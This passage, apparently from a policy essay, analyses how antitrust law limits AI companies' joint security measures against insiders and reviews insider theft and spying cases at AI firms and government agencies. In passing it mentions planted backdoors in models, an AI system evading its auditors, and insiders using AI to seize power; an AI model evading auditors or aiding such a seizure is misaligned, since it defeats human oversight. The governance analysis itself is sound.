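The companies would be at less risk under antitrust law if they shared facts and each decided alone how to act on them. In 1925 the Supreme Court let cement makers warn one another about builders who were abusing fixed-price contracts to get more cement than they were owed. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably tell others that it had dismissed an engineer for copying weights. The warning would have to be accurate, because an innocent engineer could sue for defamation. It would also deter less than a joint hiring ban, since a company short of researchers could ignore it.

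Agreements not to hire are especially risky in this industry because Silicon Valley has a history of them. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Intel and three other technology companies over promises not to recruit one another's staff. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. In 2016 the Justice Department and the FTC warned employers that agreements on hiring or pay that serve no legitimate joint project, known as *naked* agreements, could lead to criminal charges. Both agencies kept this position in their January 2025 guidelines. Juries acquitted the defendants in several early prosecutions, but the department won its first jury conviction for fixing wages in 2025.

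Prosecutors would have little reason to challenge an agreement among AI companies not to hire anyone proven to have stolen secrets, because its purpose is to protect them and it would hardly affect anyone else's pay. An engineer shut out this way might still sue. Someone kept for five years from a job paying $1 million a year could claim $15 million, because antitrust law triples damages.

### Common vetting and deferred pay

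Companies could probably agree on what a background check should include, such as confirming past jobs and asking about foreign funding, as long as each still made its own hiring decisions.

An agreement to defer pay carries more antitrust risk. If every frontier company agreed to hold back a tenth of an engineer's vested shares for three years after the engineer leaves, a court might treat the agreement as wage-fixing, because companies compete for staff partly through the terms of their share grants. The companies could argue that a common waiting period protects the public from theft, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about public safety in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). It would be safer for an outside organisation to publish a model contract that each company can adopt, change or ignore. Each company would then decide how much to hold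 back and for how long, although the first to adopt the contract might lose recruits.

### Expelling a company

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wires to Harold Silver's securities businesses in Dallas, which were not members, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that such a collective refusal to deal would ordinarily be illegal per se. The exchange's duty under federal law to police its members might have excused the order, but not when Silver had no chance to hear the accusation and reply.

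*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) was more favourable to private groups. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal, because the cooperative, unlike the stock exchange, was not relying on a federal law to excuse its conduct.

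The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a company lawfully, because developers can train and sell models without belonging to it. If the Forum's members also jointly refused to do business with the company, the punishment would be much harsher and a stronger deterrent. But that refusal might well be illegal, because three of the members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out computing power that smaller developers need. In either case, written charges and a hearing before people with no stake in the outcome would help the Forum defend its decision in court and reduce the chance of punishing an innocent company.

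### A verified pause

Some proposals would have AI companies jointly stop work when a model proves dangerous. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that this is legally risky because an agreement to stop developing and releasing products limits output.

The antitrust risk of joint enforcement depends on how the companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have described a scheme in which outside testers examine each model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court may hold it illegal per se. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be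 easier to defend, but a company would still have to pause work because another company's model had failed a test.

A narrower agreement to guard against insiders would have the same problem. Suppose the companies agreed that none would train a larger model until an auditor confirmed that its chief executive could not access the weights alone. The agreement would be meant to improve controls, but it would still delay new products. As Felstead points out, the terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

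### Events of 2026

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether to replace them, and the comment period closed in April. In a comment titled *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, urged the agencies to promise that they would not ordinarily challenge joint work on AI standards and safety testing. His proposal excluded naked agreements on price, output or wages.

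Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large-scale *distillation* by Chinese developers, who were using the outputs of American models to train their own. Each company could see only the suspicious accounts on its own service, which gave the three a practical reason to cooperate. In April Bloomberg reported that they were working together to combat distillation. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the case when asked but said that his team monitored such things in AI.

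The cooperation seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, later testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his testimony in support of a new law. Distillation is mostly done by outsiders, but the same company lawyers would have to approve warnings about a dishonest employee.

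Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks first sought an exemption on 13 July, in an amendment they submitted to the annual defence bill. The amendment is printed in the Congressional Record (2026), after *Senate Resolution 801*. On 23 July they and two members of the House introduced a separate bill.

The amendment would protect exchanging information or providing help to address listed AI security risks. Its definition of unauthorised access includes copying model weights and planting a backdoor, so it would cover warnings about many of the kinds of theft and subversion that companies fear from their staff. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. This part of the amendment would not permit price-fixing or boycotts, so it probably would not protect an agreement on pay or a ban on hiring.

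The amendment would also let companies coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI development if they first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. But it would do less to help companies restrain their leaders, because a chief executive whose own company had approved their access might not count as unauthorised. Companies could still share warnings if the misuse involved another listed risk, such as a weapon or an AI system that evaded its auditors.

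The dispute became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that the companies need not wait for an exemption to start reassuring the public.

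Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on the subject, since as a commissioner in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

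On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The next day, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed, largely through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, quoted in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026), warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements".

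The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show an agreement, so the subscribers suing must show that the executives committed to something, not merely that they liked the same idea. They must also show that the agreement cost them money. As of 3 October, no court had certified them to represent other subscribers, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

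The companies' request has met opposition in Washington. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A Law360 headline gives the administration's view: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

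An antitrust exemption was still being debated in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

### Whether the fear is genuine

Antitrust law could deter useful cooperation even if most of that cooperation is legal. Suppose a joint programme to detect insiders is worth $20 million to a company, and its lawyers estimate a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over it. If the plaintiffs' losses were $500 million, the company would owe $1.5 billion after trebling. The expected cost would be $30 million, so the company would turn the programme down. If it owed only the actual losses, the expected cost would fall to $10 million and it would go ahead.

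Security researchers also need to act quickly. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of collaboration. The problem may be worse for small companies, which have fewer lawyers to ask. People who had advised the sponsors of the July bill wrote the article, so it was not neutral, but in 2014 the agencies also found that antitrust concerns made companies reluctant to share information about hackers. The agencies announced that antitrust law was not a "roadblock" to such sharing, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

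Critics think the companies exaggerate the problem because they want cover for collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts points out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel-pipe makers did. AI companies have also cooperated without an exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum had already agreed to share information about threats. Just Security itself accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating.

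Both sides are probably right about different measures. Companies can reasonably fear lawsuits over a pause, common pay terms or a ban on hiring. But sharing anonymous incident reports and writing an open security standard carry little legal risk, so a company that has done neither is more likely to be protecting its secrets, avoiding the cost or sparing its leaders an awkward rule. A request for permission to do one specific thing would also be more believable than a request for a general exemption, because officials could see who might lose from it.

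### Routes to legality

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either could reassure companies that want to create a list of dismissed insiders. But the answer often takes months, and it doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

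The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time owe only actual damages if they lose. This would solve the problem in the $20 million example if the programme qualified as joint research. However, Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. He suggests amending it to allow restrictions that are tied to specific dangers, limited in time and subject to review. Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004, but the limit on damages protects the body, not the companies that take part.

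Companies can also gain immunity by acting under the policy of an American state. The state must clearly intend to replace competition with regulation, and its officials must actively supervise the companies. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, lost this protection in 2015 because no state official had supervised it when it told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. For example, California could set up a register of AI staff dismissed for theft, let the companies run it and have officials review each entry. A panel of rival chief executives acting on its own would probably not qualify.

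Federal law can create a similar national system, as it has for stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must tell FINRA, the industry's private regulator, why they dismissed a broker, and other firms can see the record before hiring that broker.

A binding rule is the most reliable option. If Congress required every frontier developer to have two people approve access to model weights, a company that complied would not be conspiring with anyone. It also would not have to trust its rivals to pay for the same control, because the government could punish those that didn't. The companies can legally lobby for such a rule together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961, even when the law they seek would hurt their competitors.

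Nearly all of these routes depend on the state, though most require its permission rather than its power to punish. The main exception is control imposed by someone outside the industry. An insurer or a large customer can decide on its own to demand the same safeguards from every AI company it deals with, without any agreement among the companies. A mutual insurer owned by the AI companies would fit this exception less easily, because its owners would be competitors making a joint decision.

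## Recorded insider cases and what the state did in them

Prosecutors and employers have accused several insiders at AI companies of stealing secrets or spying on executives. In the best-known cases, the company noticed first but needed the state to search private accounts or stop a suspect from leaving the country. Insiders have also betrayed government agencies, despite vetting and the threat of prison.

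### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had hidden it, wrapped in toilet paper, about two days earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had filmed an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use.

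OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who planted it. A second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. The authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. According to Constantin (2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*), he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the flight was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

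If the allegations are true, dismissing Alfozan as soon as OpenAI suspected him might have prompted him to leave sooner. Prosecutors had asked a court to keep the case sealed until the arrest because of this risk. Although OpenAI could cancel his badge, only the state could stop him from boarding the plane.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is in jail without bail, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They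 have not charged him with espionage.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in a meeting room could capture research insights, and controls on the weights would not prevent that. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and by mid-October officials had not said whether anyone had decrypted them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google took much longer to catch Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about the centres' chips and software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024) describes how he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. Within weeks of his first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at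 about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He later founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google.

Google noticed a new upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement.

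He resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google locked his laptop, searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. Surveillance footage also showed that a colleague had scanned his badge at the office while he was in China.

The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing. A week later it got a warrant for his personal accounts and found the files. Google had the logs and the footage, but it could not have compelled him to hand over his belongings or to stay.

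A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and a trial jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

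Ding's restitution equals about 13 months of the salary that the Chinese start-up offered him. Another engineer with a similar offer might accept that risk, especially if he expected to leave before anyone noticed. A more capable thief might face a longer sentence, since the judge considered Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took missile-detection secrets from a Californian company, was sentenced to 46 months, the U.S. Department of Justice reports.

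In October 2026 the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the theft, which Google could not easily reach itself (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

A civil suit can move faster than a prosecution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged that its engineer Xuechen Li copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, the same day he completed a sale of about $7 million of his shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI (dates from xAI's complaint, reported in TechNadu, *Elon Musk’s xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer*). xAI says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, when it confronted him (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher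 Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

xAI sued on 28 August, and a judge issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September, less than six weeks after the alleged copying. xAI had done the investigating, but the order worked because a court could punish Li for ignoring it. His shares gave xAI little hold over him, since he had already turned $7 million of them into cash.

The state's involvement also made the civil case harder. Li was under criminal investigation, and his lawyer argued that obeying parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

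xAI had less success against the rival that had recruited him. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed its separate suit against OpenAI, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The judge, Rita Lin, reasoned that employers could otherwise face liability whenever they asked candidates about past work, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. This is a sensible protection for people changing jobs, but it makes it harder to punish a company that benefits from a theft without openly asking for one.

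### Anthony Levandowski's bankruptcy and pardon

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, and the next month he left to start a company that Uber soon bought. About a year after the download, a supplier accidentally sent Google's car business, by then called Waymo, a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's own. Waymo investigated and sued Uber. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, after he would not cooperate with its defence, and later settled with Waymo for shares worth about $245 million.

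Google also took Levandowski to private arbitration for breaking his employment contract and luring away colleagues. It won an award that had reached $179 million by March 2020, when a court confirmed it. He filed for bankruptcy the same day, listing assets of no more than $100 million, so he couldn't pay much of what he owed. Before buying his company, Uber had promised to cover claims his former employer brought against him, and in 2022 it agreed to pay a large part of a settlement with Google. A rival can therefore protect an insider from private penalties, but not from a prison sentence.

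The judge in Waymo's lawsuit referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who charged Levandowski in August 2019. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. In August 2020 the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a penalty no arbitrator could have imposed, but let him delay serving it until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served a day.

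### Three insiders with security clearances

If the threat of prison were enough to control insiders, government agencies should rarely have serious breaches. They vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and everyone who handles their secrets knows that betraying those secrets is a crime.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Investigators first pursued a scientist named Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at an army laboratory who had helped it with the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the science alone could not settle where the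 spores came from. The FBI did establish that Ivins had spent unusually long nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. Requiring a second person in the laboratory would have made it harder to prepare the spores unseen.

Edward Snowden worked for the National Security Agency through a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong with many classified documents, and newspapers began publishing stories based on them in June. Within about ten days of the first story, Booz Allen had dismissed him and prosecutors had charged him. But he reached Moscow, where American officials have been unable to arrest him, and Russia made him a citizen in 2022. A court also awarded the US government more than $5 million from his book and speeches.

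Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group for about a year. His superiors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors deliberately kept the full details of his behavior from security officials. Once the leak became public in April 2023, the FBI got his name and address from the chat company's billing records and arrested him within a week. The Air Force disciplined 15 people after the documents had spread across the internet, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

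None of these men seems to have acted for the kind of payment in the economic models. Snowden said he acted on principle, and Teixeira wanted to impress his online friends. The threat of prison did not stop Jérôme Kerviel, the French trader, either.

### Whether catching more people works better than longer sentences

The criminal cases differed greatly in how long it took anyone to notice.

| Insider | From first act to discovery | From discovery to charges | Result |
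|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan (alleged) | 2 days | 9 days | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Ding | 18 months | 3 months | Just under a year in prison |
| Levandowski | About a year | Over 2½ years | 18 months, pardoned |
| Ivins (never tried) | Days | No charges | Died before charges |
| Snowden | Months | About ten days | Living in Russia |
| Teixeira | About a year | A week | 15 years in prison |

The state can act very quickly once it has identified a suspect. But Ding and Teixeira each took secrets for about a year, and a longer maximum sentence would not have exposed either man sooner.

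The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much stronger evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters crime than that the severity of punishment does. Making long sentences longer seemed to deter very little. Nagin also distinguished between police catching people after a crime and police discouraging crime by standing guard. A colleague who must approve access to model weights plays the same role as police standing guard.

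Newer evidence supports him. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø studied an expansion of Denmark's DNA database, which made repeat offenders easier to identify without changing their sentences. Adding offenders to the database cut their reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. If insiders responded the same way, raising their chance of detection from 50% to 55%, a 10% rise, would cut breaches by more than a fifth.

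That is a large assumption. Most deterrence research concerns burglary, theft and violence, and the Danish study followed people whom police had already charged with a crime. An engineer with a large salary and no criminal record may fear even a short sentence more than those people do, while a trained spy may fear it less. Certainty of detection also can't fully replace punishment, since detection would deter nobody if it had no consequences.

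Still, the evidence suggests that companies and the state should have different jobs. Google had records of Ding's uploads from the start but found the pattern only when it reviewed them in December 2023. An earlier search would probably have protected more secrets than a harsher law would have. Better monitoring by companies also makes the state's penalties more frightening, because staff have more reason to expect them.

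### State power over a whole company

None of these cases involved the chief executive of a frontier AI company. Private bodies have struggled to discipline such executives, as OpenAI's board found when it tried to dismiss Sam Altman.

The state has more power over a company than its board does. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, without needing a conviction, a directors' vote or staff consent. The models returned on 1 July.

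This shows that a government can halt an AI company's business within days, but it is weaker evidence that a government can restrain the company's leaders. An executive could still use a model inside the company after it is withdrawn from customers. To prevent that, officials would have to inspect the company's internal systems and know whom to watch.

A government that wanted the technology for itself could also use the same power. An executive order that month had called the government's early access to new models voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system. OpenAI, for instance, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Information reported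 in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Outsiders who cannot see the criteria cannot check whether officials treat a friendly company and a critical one alike, though secrecy doesn't prove favouritism and some details of security tests should stay secret. Rules meant to stop a chief executive from seizing power could then help a president do so, because a company that could lose billions from a delay has a strong reason to please officials. It might offer political support or remove a restriction on how the government uses its models.

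Government secrecy has hidden misconduct before. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records, a programme Snowden had exposed, was illegal. Tighter insider controls at the agency might have protected its legitimate secrets, but they would also have kept the programme hidden for longer.

Courts provide some protection. Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions even though officials had presented the case as a matter of national security. He is also hearing Alfozan's case, and has said he worries that the defence is not getting all the evidence it should. Courts cannot review a pardon in the same way. A president could pardon an AI executive who had helped him break federal law, and the executive might count on the pardon in advance. Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes, so a California prosecutor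 could still bring charges if the conduct also broke state law.

The danger of misuse is a reason to divide the state's power as well as the company's. Congress could publish the grounds for withdrawing a model, let companies appeal quickly to a court, and require officials to explain their decisions to legislators from both parties. These measures would slow the government down, which could do harm in a real emergency. They would also fail if the government stopped obeying courts.

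### What is missing from the record

Court cases alone can't tell us how well the threat of prison or dismissal deters insiders, because they leave out both the people who were deterred and the thieves nobody noticed. Suppose 100 insiders consider stealing secrets. There would be four recorded cases if fear stopped 90 of them and companies caught four of the other ten, but also if fear stopped nobody and companies caught four of the 100.

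Known cases are also a biased sample. A company may dismiss a suspected thief quietly to avoid bad publicity, and an intelligence service has good reason to hide a successful theft. Careless insiders like Ding are probably easier to catch than skilled ones, so the record may make companies look better at detection than they are. It may also overstate how often the state gets involved, since these cases become public through arrests and lawsuits.

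No known case involves an attempt to seize power with AI, and none of the cases here involves stolen weights from a frontier model. The insiders at technology companies mostly stood to gain a better job or their own business, which they could enjoy only if they avoided arrest. Someone who expected to control the police would weigh the risk of arrest differently, and if they succeeded, there might be no independent prosecutor left to record the case.
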